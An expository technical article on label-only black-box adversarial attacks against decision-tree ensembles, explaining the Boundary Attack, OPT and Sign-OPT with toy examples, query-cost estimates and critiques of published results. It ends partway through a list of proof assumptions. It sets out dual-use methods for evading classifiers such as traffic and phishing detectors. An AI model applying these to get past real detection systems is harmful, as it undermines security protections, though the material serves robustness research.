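# Label-only black-box attacks on decision-tree ensembles: Sign-OPT, HopSkipJumpAttack and their query cost

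## Tree ensembles, adversarial distance and label-only access

A tree ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds, gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT) and random forests, are widely used on tabular data, which consists of records with a fixed set of columns, such as credit applications, patient measurements or summaries of network traffic. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi et al., 2025) still describes boosted trees and other ensemble methods as dominant on such data.

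A small, well-chosen change to the input often changes the class a tree ensemble predicts, as it does with neural networks. A hard-label attack searches for such a change when the model returns only the predicted class. The OPT attack (2018), Sign-OPT (2019) and HopSkipJumpAttack (2019) came out of research on neural networks, whose scores usually vary continuously with the input. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps, which causes much of the difficulty these attacks have with trees.

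### Trees and leaf boxes

Each internal node of a decision tree holds one feature and one threshold. An input goes to the left child if its value on that feature is at or below the threshold and to the right child otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. For a two-class problem, an ensemble of K trees adds up the K numbers and takes the sign:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{K} f_t(x)\right)$$

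GBDT fits its trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the sum so far, while a random forest fits its trees independently on random samples of the data and averages them. This difference hardly matters to an attacker after training. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, treat both kinds of model as sums of trees, and so do Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*. With more than two classes, a boosted model usually has a separate set of trees for each class and predicts the class with the largest sum.

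Chen and colleagues also give a simple way to work out which inputs reach a given leaf. At the root, every feature can take any value. Each split along the path cuts one feature's range at a threshold, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes. An input reaches one leaf in each of the K trees, so it lies in K boxes at once. The overlap of these boxes is also a box, called the leaf box. All inputs in it reach the same leaves, so they get the same sum and the same label.

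A toy ensemble has two trees and two features. Tree 1 returns −1 if x₁ ≤ 0.5. If x₁ > 0.5, it returns −1 when x₂ ≤ 0.6 and +2 otherwise. Tree 2 returns −1 if x₁ ≤ 0.55 and +2 otherwise. The point x₀ = (0.30, 0.40) gets −1 from both trees, so its sum is −2 and its class is −1. Tree 1 has three leaves and Tree 2 has two, which makes six pairs. One pair is impossible because it requires both x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ > 0.55, so there are five leaf boxes. The point x₀ lies in the box where x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ can be anything.

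Real ensembles have the same geometry on a much larger scale. One model in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) has 300 trees of depth 8 over 28 features. Each tree has up to 256 leaves, so there are up to about 10⁷²² ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Counting the thresholds shows that at most about 10⁹⁶ of these combinations can contain an input, which is still far too many to list.

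The sum is constant inside a leaf box, so its gradient there is zero. At a threshold where the sum jumps, the gradient does not exist.

### The smallest change that works

An adversarial example is an input x₀ + δ that lies close to the original x₀ and gets a different label from the model. How close depends on the norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. As Kantchelian and colleagues point out, the choice affects what kind of change comes out on top: ℓ1 favours changes to a few features, ℓ2 small changes to more of them, and ℓ∞ a change spread evenly over all of them. The minimal adversarial distance is

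$$r_p^* = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_0+\delta) \neq f(x_0)$$

For trees, this is the distance to the nearest leaf box with a different label. Each feature has a gap, which is zero if its value lies within the box's range and otherwise the distance to the nearer end of that range. The distance to the box is the norm of these gaps. In the toy ensemble, either of two boxes could be the nearest. An attacker can reach one by raising x₁ alone by 0.25, and the other by raising both features by 0.20 (strictly, slightly more, since the threshold itself belongs to the left branch).

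| Norm | x₁ by 0.25 | Both by 0.20 | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The nearest adversarial example under ℓ∞ can be in a different box from the nearest one under ℓ1 or ℓ2, so results in different norms are not interchangeable, even for the same model and input.

Finding r* exactly for a large ensemble is hard (Kantchelian and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete), so in practice people often work with bounds. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If an attacker finds that (0.60, 0.40) is labeled +1, then r* is at most 0.30, but the attacker can't tell from this how much smaller it might be. Verification gives a lower bound by proving that no input within some radius has a different label. Every point within 0.15 of x₀ has x₁ ≤ 0.45 and therefore lies in the same leaf box, so r* is at least 0.15.

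The tightness of such bounds varies a lot. On boosted trees for a small diabetes dataset, with features scaled from 0 to 1, Zhang and colleagues report an average ℓ∞ lower bound of 0.047, an exact r* of 0.056 and an upper bound of 0.059 from their own attack. On a 1,000-tree model that separates handwritten 2s from 6s, the corresponding ℓ2 figures are 0.058, 0.183 and 0.245. For the digit model, the two bounds alone would give r* only to within a factor of about four.

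The asymmetry matters most when an attack fails, because the failure is no evidence of a lower bound. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) examines two detectors of malicious network traffic, a random forest and a model built with XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees. The detectors still caught 99.8% and 99.3% of the altered attack flows when SimBA, a black-box search that tries the two ends of each feature's permitted interval, had its largest budget. But a search of this kind could skip a tree's split points, and changing features one at a time could miss a combination that works. The researchers therefore ran a search that takes account of the splits, and then solved the problem exactly with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). The exact solution established that the detectors were robust to the changes under study, which the failed attacks could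 not have done.

### What the attacker can observe

A white-box attacker knows the model's full structure and parameters. With a neural network, the attacker can compute exact gradients, which most of the classic attacks follow. A tree ensemble provides no useful gradient, but its thresholds and leaf values greatly help an attacker who searches over the boxes into which the thresholds divide the input space.

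Black-box attackers have less access to the model than white-box attackers. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey, separates attacks that use the model's scores, such as class probabilities, from attacks that use only its decisions. It puts transfer attacks in a third category, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and hopes that the adversarial examples also fool the target.

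Scores allow a standard workaround when gradients are out of reach. The attacker nudges feature j by a small amount h, reads off the change in some loss L, and estimates the slope as

$$\hat{g}_j = \frac{L(x + h e_j) - L(x)}{h}$$

where $e_j$ is the unit vector for feature j. ZOO, an early score-based attack, works this way. On trees it can fail badly even with full access to scores, because a small nudge usually stays inside the leaf box and the estimate comes out as zero. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured the damage on an XGBoost detector of phishing addresses. They averaged its accuracy over attack budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations per feature. Under ZOO the average was 0.980, against 0.981 with no attack at all. Under Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, it was 0.362.

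These are single runs on 300 examples. The two attacks had unequal budgets, but the difference favoured ZOO, which made 980 queries at each budget level with 48 features, against 150 in total for Square Attack. Giving ZOO up to ten times as many steps did not help. The random forest held up somewhat less well under ZOO, at 0.915. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to smoother boundaries from averaging, but a forest's score is still a step function, so "finer steps" is probably a better description.

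The workaround also fails for neural networks when the attacker sees only labels. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, using a loss common in white-box attacks, the score of the original class minus the best score among the others. With only labels, the scores become 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest, so the loss has one constant value where the label is unchanged and a lower constant value where it has changed. In the toy ensemble, moving x₁ from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the label at −1 and gives a slope of zero. Moving it from 0.55 to 0.56 flips the label to +1 and gives a slope of 2/0.01 = 200, but this is no more useful because it depends on the step size, and a step a tenth as long across the boundary would give 2,000.

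A query to a two-class model therefore returns at most one bit. A ten-class model could return up to 3.3 bits, but an attacker who accepts any wrong class only uses whether the label is wrong. A query gives the most information when both answers are about equally likely beforehand, so binary search uses queries well. Given one point on each side of the boundary, the attacker tests the midpoint and halves the interval, and ten queries narrow a segment of length 1 to about 0.001. A query deep inside the original class's region gives almost no information. On a tree ensemble, a second query in the same leaf box gives none, and a label-only attacker does not know where the boxes are.

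### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It is usually counted as the first label-only method, though they cite older label-only attacks on linear classifiers and on classifiers where one class fills a convex region. They claim only the first effective attack on complex models and natural image datasets. *SurFree* (2021) traces the main techniques, including binary search for the decision boundary and gradient estimation at it, to digital watermarking research from 1997 onwards.

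The attacker starts from a point that the model already misclassifies, however far it is from the original input, and moves toward that input, whereas attacks usually start at the original input and search outward.

1. Draw random inputs, with each feature uniform over its allowed range, until the model misclassifies one. To reach a specific target class, start from any input that the model assigns to that class.
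2. Take a sideways step. Draw a Gaussian noise vector, scale its length to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original, add it to the current point, and project the result back onto the sphere around the original. The candidate is now exactly as far away as before. Query it.
3. If the candidate still has a wrong label, move it towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance and query again. If the label is still wrong, the candidate becomes the current point. Otherwise the current point stays where it was.
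4. Adjust the step sizes. Shrink δ if far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep a wrong label, and enlarge it if the share is near half or above. Shrink ε if the inward steps fail too often, and enlarge it if they nearly always succeed.
5. Repeat until ε has shrunk to almost nothing.

(The δ here is a step size, unrelated to the perturbation δ in the definition of r*.)

The target in step 4 is one half because, close to a boundary that is flat at the scale of the step, a random sideways move is about equally likely to land on either side. A share well below half suggests that the boundary bends within the length of the step, so the step is too long.

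The walk is slow by construction and needs a very large number of queries. With ε at 0.01, halving the distance takes about 69 successful inward moves at two queries each, or 138 queries even if every candidate succeeds. In practice a large share of candidates fail, and ε has to shrink as the walk gets closer. The attack uses a rejected candidate only to make a small adjustment to the step sizes, so the next direction is as random as the last.

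However, the Boundary Attack finds adversarial examples close to the original inputs. On a network for the MNIST handwritten digits, Brendel and colleagues report a median squared ℓ2 distance per pixel of 0.0036, against 0.0022 for the gradient-based Carlini & Wagner attack and 0.0043 for DeepFool, another gradient-based method. The attack also got past defensive distillation, a training technique that hides a network's gradients. A basic gradient attack failed completely on the distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack's figure on MNIST rose only to 0.0042. Brendel and colleagues call the results "fairly similar", which is a little generous, since the figure more than doubled on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. That is about a 50% increase in actual distance. Tree ensembles also hide their gradients, though not by design, and Chen and colleagues note that the Boundary Attack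 runs on trees unchanged because it needs only labels. But the boundary of a tree ensemble consists of flat faces that meet at sharp corners, where a walk that accepts only improvements can stall.

### Queries and seconds

An attack's efficiency can be measured in queries or in running time. Someone probing a remote service that charges for calls or limits them cares about the number of queries, while a developer testing their own model locally cares about running time. Brendel and colleagues counted calls to the model because the count does not depend on how well the code is written. Zhang and colleagues measured running time because they wanted to include white-box attacks, for which there is no obvious way to count queries.

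Query count and running time can rank attacks in opposite orders, mainly because only some queries can be sent in batches. Suppose one attack needs 1,000 queries in 10 batches of 100, and another needs 500 queries in sequence because each depends on the last answer, as in binary search. If each call takes 50 milliseconds regardless of batch size, the first attack finishes in half a second and the second takes 25 seconds.

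The attack's own computation also takes time. Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks with 20 threads per task against an XGBoost model with fast, multi-threaded batch prediction. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, calls to the XGBoost library took 72.8% of Sign-OPT's running time and 57.3% of HopSkipJumpAttack's. A query count leaves out the remaining 42.7% of HopSkipJumpAttack's time.

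## How the OPT attack searches over directions

The OPT attack, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches over directions, whereas the Boundary Attack walks randomly along the decision boundary. The attacker picks a direction from the original input, measures how far the input has to move that way before its label changes, and adjusts the direction to shorten this distance. They tested the attack on boosted trees as well as neural networks, apparently a first for a label-only attack.

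### The boundary distance

For a direction θ, the boundary distance is

$$g(\theta) = \min_{\lambda > 0} \lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\left(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq f(x_0)$$

Because θ is divided by its length, only its direction matters. To reach a specific class, the attacker changes the condition to require that the label equal that class. The attack looks for the direction with the smallest g(θ), and the adversarial example is the point at that distance along it.

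With the ℓ2 norm, the smallest value of g over all directions is r*, because the nearest adversarial example must lie in some direction from x₀. Minimizing g therefore has the same answer as the original problem, and for a large tree ensemble the exact answer is just as hard to find. But g assigns each direction a real number, so the attacker can determine which of two directions is better and by how much, rather than only whether a point is adversarial.

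In the toy ensemble, x₀ is at (0.30, 0.40), and the label changes where x₁ exceeds 0.55, or where x₁ exceeds 0.50 and x₂ exceeds 0.60. A direction in two dimensions is just an angle, measured here from the x₁ axis towards the x₂ axis:

| Angle | g | Where the ray meets the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.250 | the face x₁ = 0.55 |
| 20° | 0.266 | the face x₁ = 0.55 |
| 38.7° | 0.320 | the corner (0.55, 0.60) |
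| 45° | 0.283 | the corner (0.50, 0.60) |
| 60° | 0.400 | the face x₁ = 0.50 |

Turning from 20° to 19° lowers g from 0.2660 to 0.2644, so the attacker can tell that the turn helped. A search that starts at 20° and keeps reducing g in small steps ends at 0°, where g equals r*. A search that starts at 60° stops at 45°, where g is 0.283 and rises on both sides. The label never changes in any direction that does not increase x₁, so g is infinite for half of all directions, and the attacker has to start from a direction where g is finite.

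Cheng and colleagues describe g as "usually continuous", meaning that a small turn usually changes the distance only slightly. They make the same claim for GBDT and support it with plots of a two-feature model, whose g has no jumps even though the classifier's output does. Similarly, the toy ensemble's g bends sharply at 38.7° and 45° but does not jump between them. These examples are weak evidence for models with hundreds of features, and g does jump if a ray clips the corner of a leaf box and a slight turn makes it miss.

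The ℓ∞ norm needs a different objective. Cheng and colleagues found g harder to minimise when they measured distance by the largest single change, so they fix a budget ε for that change and penalise only the excess:

$$\min_{\lambda > 0} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\max\left\{\lambda \frac{|\theta_i|}{\|\theta\|_\infty} - \varepsilon,\ 0\right\}\right)^2$$

The condition on the label is unchanged. The sum reaches zero once the attacker finds an adversarial example that changes no feature by more than ε. This version therefore tests whether the attack can succeed within ε, instead of minimizing the ℓ∞ distortion.

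### Measuring the distance with labels

The model returns only labels, so the attacker finds g for a new direction θ with a coarse search followed by a binary search. The attacker first queries points along the ray at distances α, 2α, 3α and so on until the label changes. The boundary then lies within the last interval, which the attacker halves until it is short enough. If θ points at a known input of another class, the label must change by the time the search reaches that input, which limits the number of coarse steps.

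This search is guaranteed to find g only if the label does not change twice within one coarse step. If the ray passes through a region of another class thinner than α, the search can step over it and find a boundary further out. The distance it returns is then larger than g, but it is still an upper bound on r*.

After the first measurement, almost every direction the attacker tries is close to one with a known distance v, so a cheaper local search is enough:

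1. Query the point at distance v along the new direction.
2. If it still has the original label, increase the distance by 1% at a time until the label changes. If the label has already changed, decrease the distance by 1% at a time until the original label comes back.
3. The last two distances now bracket the boundary. Halve the interval between them until it is shorter than a set tolerance.
4. Return the far end of the interval, which has a wrong label.

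The number of queries depends largely on the tolerance, which *batch_attack.py*, a script in a co-author's public code repository, sets at 0.00001. Suppose the attacker knows that g is 0.26604 at 20° in the toy ensemble and wants its value at 17°. Along 17°, the points at distances 0.26604 and 0.26338 have a wrong label, but the point at 0.26075 has the original one. These three queries leave an interval about 0.0026 wide. Nine halvings, at one query each, bring it below the tolerance, so the attacker uses 12 queries to find that g(17°) is about 0.2614.

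An evaluation also takes about twelve queries at larger distances. When g is near 1, the 1% bracket is 0.01 wide and takes ten halvings, plus two queries to set it up. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) says each evaluation takes "tens of queries", which is somewhat higher but allows for longer searches. The local search takes few queries only if the new distance is close to the old one. If a small turn doubled the distance, the attacker would need 70 steps of 1% to bracket the boundary.

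The local search also finds a boundary near v, which may not be the first one along the ray. On a tree ensemble, the label can change and change back several times before distance v without the attacker noticing.

### The random gradient-free update

Once the attacker can measure g, they can minimise it with any zeroth-order method, that is, any optimisation method that needs only function values. Cheng and colleagues use an existing one called the randomised gradient-free method, which in their tests did better than changing one coordinate at a time. The attacker draws a vector u with random Gaussian entries and computes

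$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\, u$$

with β set to 0.005. The fraction is an estimate of the slope of g along u. The attacker then replaces θ with θ − ηĝ, where η is a step size. If g falls along u, the slope is negative and θ moves towards u. If g rises, θ moves away from u, and a steeper slope moves it further in either case. Over many draws, the parts of u that have nothing to do with the true gradient cancel out, and for a smooth g and a small β the average of ĝ comes close to the gradient.

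A single draw gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient when there are many features. If g is roughly linear over the distance of the probe, the expected squared length of the noise is d + 1 times that of the gradient, where d is the number of features. Cheng and colleagues average 20 draws, which divides this by 20. The noise then has about 1.5 times the squared length of the gradient for HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions with 28 features, and about 39 times for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. An individual step on MNIST therefore goes mostly in a random direction.

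They also tried other numbers of draws on a neural network for MNIST:

| Draws per step | Average ℓ2 distortion | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.053 | 9,820 |
| 5 | 1.055 | 59,901 |
| 10 | 1.035 | 63,652 |
| 20 | 1.011 | 126,486 |
| 25 | 1.010 | 146,516 |

Going from 10 draws to 20 doubled the queries and lowered the distortion by about 2%. It isn't clear how much of the improvement in this table comes from better gradient estimates, because the runs with more draws also used more queries. An attacker with a limited query budget would probably do better with 5 or 10 draws than with 20.

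The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Measure g along 100 random directions and start from the one with the smallest value.
2. Draw 20 random vectors, measure g(θ + βu) for each, and average the 20 estimates to get ĝ.
3. Use a backtracking line search to choose the step size η. This means trying a step, measuring g at the new direction, and shrinking the step if g has not fallen enough.
4. Move to the new direction and go back to step 2, until the queries run out or g stops falling.

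The line search uses extra queries, but it makes the attack more stable, and the attacker doesn't have to tune η by hand. Trying 100 starting directions is also worth the extra queries because a search can end at very different distances depending on where it starts, as the toy ensemble shows.

### Where the queries go

At 12 queries per value of g, one gradient estimate from 20 draws takes 240 queries, since the attacker already has g(θ) from the previous step. Each step size in the line search takes about 12 more. If the search tries five, a full iteration takes about 300 queries.

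Nearly all of these queries go into measuring small differences precisely. In the toy ensemble at 20°, a probe that turns the direction by 0.005 radians (about 0.3°) changes g by only 0.0005. If the attacker measured g to within 0.001, the error could be larger than that difference. With a tolerance of 0.00001, the error is at most about 2% of it. So an attacker who wants to know the size of the slope can't save many queries by stopping the binary search early. Sign-OPT uses only the slope's sign, which takes one query per draw.

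The counter in *batch_attack.py* undercounts queries. The script measures g three times in each iteration, for the current direction, the probe and the trial step, but counts the queries for only the first two. It also misses one query whenever it brackets the boundary. If the published counts came from similar code, they would be too low as well. This is uncertain because the script uses different settings from the paper, with one draw per iteration and β at 0.001.

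### The convergence result

Cheng and colleagues prove that the search converges if g is smooth enough. They assume that g has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, which means that the gradient can change only gradually as the direction turns, at a rate of at most L. They also assume that g has a finite minimum. The attacker chooses a target δ for the length of the gradient, which has nothing to do with the perturbation δ in the definition of r*. If β is at most δ/(dL) and the error in measuring g is of order βδ², then

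$$\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(\theta_k)\|^2 \le \delta^2 \quad \text{after} \quad N = O\!\left(\frac{d}{\delta^2}\right) \text{ iterations}$$

The squared length of the gradient, averaged over the iterations, falls to δ² or below. Cheng and colleagues extend an existing bound for functions that the optimiser can evaluate exactly to the approximate values that a binary search gives. Each further query in the search halves the error, so the number of queries per measurement grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

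When the gradient is small, small changes in direction barely reduce g, but g may still be far from its minimum. The theorem therefore does not guarantee how close the final distortion is to r*.

The theorem also does not cover most tree ensembles. For these, g is smooth only while the ray keeps hitting the same flat face of the boundary. Where two faces meet, as at 45° in the toy ensemble, the slope of g changes abruptly, so its gradient is not Lipschitz-continuous. For functions that are Lipschitz-continuous but not smooth, meaning their slope is bounded but can change suddenly, Cheng and colleagues state a weaker bound of O(d²/δ³) iterations in a remark, without writing out the proof.

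The weaker bound is larger by a factor of d/δ, ignoring constants. With δ = 0.1, this factor is 280 for the 28 features of HIGGS and 7,840 for the 784 pixels of MNIST. Both bounds require g to be continuous, so neither applies if g jumps.

In practice, the attack does not meet the theorem's conditions. With 784 features, δ = 0.1 and L = 1, β must be at most about 0.00013, but the experiments use 0.005. A budget of 30,000 queries also allows only about 100 iterations, at about 300 queries each. Cheng and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but this is harder to defend for trees than for neural networks. Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem of how well the attack works on trees.

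### The comparison with the Boundary Attack

On neural networks for images, OPT found slightly smaller distortions than the Boundary Attack and needed fewer queries. These are averages for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class:

| Dataset | Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | Queries | OPT, ℓ2 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.109 | 143,357 | 1.049 | 51,683 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.150 | 220,144 | 0.145 | 133,662 |
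| ImageNet | 3.773 | 260,797 | 3.112 | 237,342 |

OPT reached a distortion of 1.011 on MNIST with 126,486 queries, close to the 0.992 of the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack. Cheng and colleagues claim that OPT needs three to four times fewer queries than the Boundary Attack for similar or smaller distortion. Interpolating between their figures suggests that this is about right for MNIST at the Boundary Attack's final distortion, but that the ratio is closer to two for CIFAR-10 and about 1.4 for ImageNet.

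Cheng and colleagues later compared OPT with the Boundary Attack at equal query budgets in the Sign-OPT paper. After 12,000 queries on CIFAR-10, OPT had an average distortion of 0.33 and the Boundary Attack 0.78. On ImageNet the two were much closer, at 4.27 and 4.62 after 160,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack brought more images below a distortion of 3.0 (41.6%, against 34.0% for OPT). OPT was an improvement, but it still needed many queries.

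### The LightGBM experiment

For the test on trees, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with LightGBM, Microsoft's library for boosted trees. The HIGGS model has 255 trees with up to 500 leaves each and separates two classes of particle collision. Its AUC is 0.8457, meaning it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other about 85% of the time. The MNIST model has 100 trees with up to 100 leaves each and classifies 98.09% of the digits correctly. Neither model limits the depth of its trees.

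They ran untargeted ℓ2 attacks and reported the average distortion at three points:

| Model | Queries | Average ℓ2 distortion | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.3458 | |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.2179 | −37% |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.1704 | −22% |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.6113 | |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.5576 | −9% |
| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.5505 | −1% |

Cheng and colleagues reported the same distortions and query counts in their July 2018 preprint and in the version they published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019. The published version also gives the numbers of trees and leaves.

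The two models respond very differently to a larger query budget. On HIGGS, the last 18,459 queries lowered the average distortion by 0.0475, and more queries might well have lowered it further. On MNIST, the last 20,372 queries lowered it by only 0.0071. That reduction per query was about 23 times smaller than in the interval before, so an attacker who pays for queries should have stopped at about 12,000 or even sooner. At about 300 queries per iteration, the first row for MNIST corresponds to at most 17 iterations, and the 27,105 queries after that lowered the average distortion by only 10%.

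A search stuck in a poor local minimum also levels off, so the flat MNIST figures don't show that 0.55 is close to r*. In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) reran OPT on the same models, got an average of 0.952 on MNIST, and blamed local minima. Noise in the gradient estimates could also contribute. It is much worse with 784 features than with 28, and if no step along a noisy estimate reduces g, the line search leaves the direction unchanged.

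Cheng and colleagues describe the changes to the inputs as imperceptible. That is reasonable for MNIST, where a distortion of 0.55 spread evenly over all the pixels would change each by about 2% of its range, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The term has no clear meaning for HIGGS, which is a table of physics measurements. Cheng and colleagues do not state how they scaled the HIGGS features, so it is hard to tell whether a distortion of 0.17 is small or large. The difference in scale also rules out comparing the HIGGS and MNIST distortions directly.

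Before the OPT paper, Kantchelian and colleagues had computed small input changes that evade boosted trees, using full access to the model. The OPT experiment showed that an attacker can find such changes with labels alone, in about 30,000 queries or fewer. The paper's claim that this experiment was the first to uncover the vulnerability of GBDT models is therefore too strong.

On MNIST, the attack found an average distortion of 0.5505 for the boosted model and 1.011 for the neural network, which reached 99.5% accuracy. The boosted model therefore appears to need only about half as large a change, but both figures are upper bounds from a search that depends heavily on its starting direction. The rerun gave 0.952 for the boosted model, which removes most of the difference.

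## How Sign-OPT needs only one query per trial direction

Sign-OPT, also by Cheng and colleagues, minimises the same boundary distance g(θ) as OPT, but spends most of its queries checking only whether the boundary in a trial direction is nearer or further than before. The attacker needs only this to decide which way to turn θ. Each check takes one query, whereas OPT takes 12 to measure the distance in each trial direction.

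### The sign test

The attacker has already measured g(θ) for the current direction. They draw a random vector u, turn slightly to the direction θ + εu, and query the point at the old distance along the new direction (ε is a small step here, unrelated to the ℓ∞ budget in OPT):

$$x_{\text{test}} = x_0 + g(\theta)\,\frac{\theta+\varepsilon u}{\|\theta+\varepsilon u\|}$$

If the label has changed, the boundary in the new direction is no further away than g(θ), so the attacker counts the turn as an improvement. If the label is still the original one, they count it as a worsening:

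$$\operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta+\varepsilon u)-g(\theta)\big) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(x_{\text{test}}) = f(x_0) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A changed label at the test point proves that the new direction is better, because g is the distance to the first label change along the ray. An unchanged label is weaker evidence that the direction is worse. The ray may have passed through a thin region of another class before reaching the test point, in which case the new direction is better but the test counts it as worse. This can happen on a tree ensemble with many small leaf boxes, but not when the boundary is a single flat surface.

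When ε is small and the current direction is not yet close to a minimum, roughly half of all random turns shorten the distance, so each query gives close to one bit of information. The test depends on an accurate value of g(θ). If the measured distance exceeds the true one by more than a small turn would change it, the model misclassifies nearly every test point, whether or not the turn shortens the distance. The attacker can use extra queries to measure g(θ) precisely because all the tests in an iteration share that measurement.

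### A tree with one split

Take a tree with a single split, where the label changes at x₁ ≥ 1, and start from x₀ = (0, 0). The current direction is θ = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two axes, so the ray meets the boundary at (1, 1) and g(θ) = √2 ≈ 1.414. With ε = 0.1, the attacker tests one turn towards each axis:

| u | Test point | Label | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.06, 0.93) | changed | −1 |
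| (0, 1) | (0.93, 1.06) | original | +1 |

The first turn is an improvement and the second a worsening. The attacker multiplies each vector by its sign and averages:

$$\hat{g} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-(1,0) + (0,1)\big] = (-0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The update θ − ηĝ raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, so the direction turns towards (1, 0). A step size of η = 0.2 reduces g from 1.414 to 1.251. With η = √2, the ray would point straight at the threshold, giving g = r* = 1.

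OPT would have measured both distances, 1.329 for the first turn and 1.518 for the second. Its local search takes 39 queries to do this, while the sign tests take two.

In exchange, the attacker no longer learns how much each turn changes g. This does no harm here because the true gradient is (−1, 1), which is parallel to ĝ. If θ starts 20° from the x₁ axis, the two tests give the same signs and so the same ĝ, but the true gradient points 25° away from it. The step still reduces g, though less directly.

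### The full attack and its query bill

With Q random vectors instead of two, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta+\varepsilon u_q)-g(\theta)\big)\,u_q$$

The attack then runs much like OPT:

1. Measure g along 100 random directions and start from the shortest.
2. Draw Q = 200 random vectors, test each with one query, and compute ĝ.
3. Use a line search to choose the step size η.
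4. Move to θ − ηĝ, measure g there with the usual local search, and go back to step 2.

The attacker measures the starting directions only once. A full search along a new ray takes perhaps 20 queries, so measuring all 100 would take about 2,000. The sign test can reduce this to roughly 200. The attacker first queries each new direction at the shortest distance found so far, and runs the full search only if the direction gives a shorter one. In a random order, about five out of 100 will do so.

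After that, each iteration takes 200 queries for the sign tests. The line search takes about 60 more, as in OPT, and its last measurement already gives g for the next iteration. Sign-OPT therefore uses about 260 queries per iteration, slightly fewer than OPT's 300, and gets information from 200 directions instead of 20. A budget of 14,000 queries allows about 50 iterations.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, work out how good the estimate is. They measure it by γ, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For a version of Sign-OPT whose Q trial vectors are perpendicular to one another, they derive

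$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma] = \sqrt{Q}\,\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma((d+1)/2)\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2Q}{\pi d}}$$

where Γ is the gamma function and d the number of features. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and Q = 200, this is about 0.40. OPT's estimate from 20 draws has a cosine of about 0.16, even though it takes 240 queries.

The formula given by Ma and colleagues suggests that using signs loses only a fairly modest amount of accuracy, although they say it "significantly sacrifices gradient accuracy". Exact slopes along the same 200 directions would give a cosine of about 0.51 and take around 2,400 queries. Most of the error comes from looking at only 200 directions in a 784-dimensional space. Signs achieve 2/π, or about 64%, of the squared cosine that exact slopes would, with a twelfth of the queries. Gradient estimation therefore needs about 7.6 times fewer queries for the same accuracy,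 which fits the claim by Cheng and colleagues that Sign-OPT needs 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

Sign-OPT uses Q = 200 trial directions per step, a value tuned on a small set of examples. A small Q gives noisy estimates that slow the attack down, while a large Q requires many queries before each step.

A variant called SVM-OPT uses the same answers more carefully. Each answer shows which side of a plane the gradient lies on, so the attacker can look for the shortest vector that agrees with all Q answers by a fixed margin. This is the problem a support vector machine (SVM) solves. In the Sign-OPT paper's tests, the two methods performed almost the same. In a later comparison by Ma and colleagues, SVM-OPT was slightly worse on one image network, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 5.07 against 4.57 for Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries. The simple average therefore seems good enough,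 and it avoids solving an optimisation problem in every iteration.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of the sign test separately from the rest of the algorithm. They ran ZO-SignSGD, an existing method that keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient estimate, on g with and without the one-query test. The test greatly reduced the number of queries. Even with the test, ZO-SignSGD did worse than Sign-OPT, which they attribute to Sign-OPT keeping the sizes of the coordinates of each u.

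### The convergence bound

For T iterations, Cheng and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(\theta)\|_2 = O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{d}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)$$

The left side is the expected length of the gradient at a random iteration of the run. The proof makes three assumptions:

- g is smooth, in the same sense as in the theorem for OPT.
- The length of its gradient never exceeds some bound σ.
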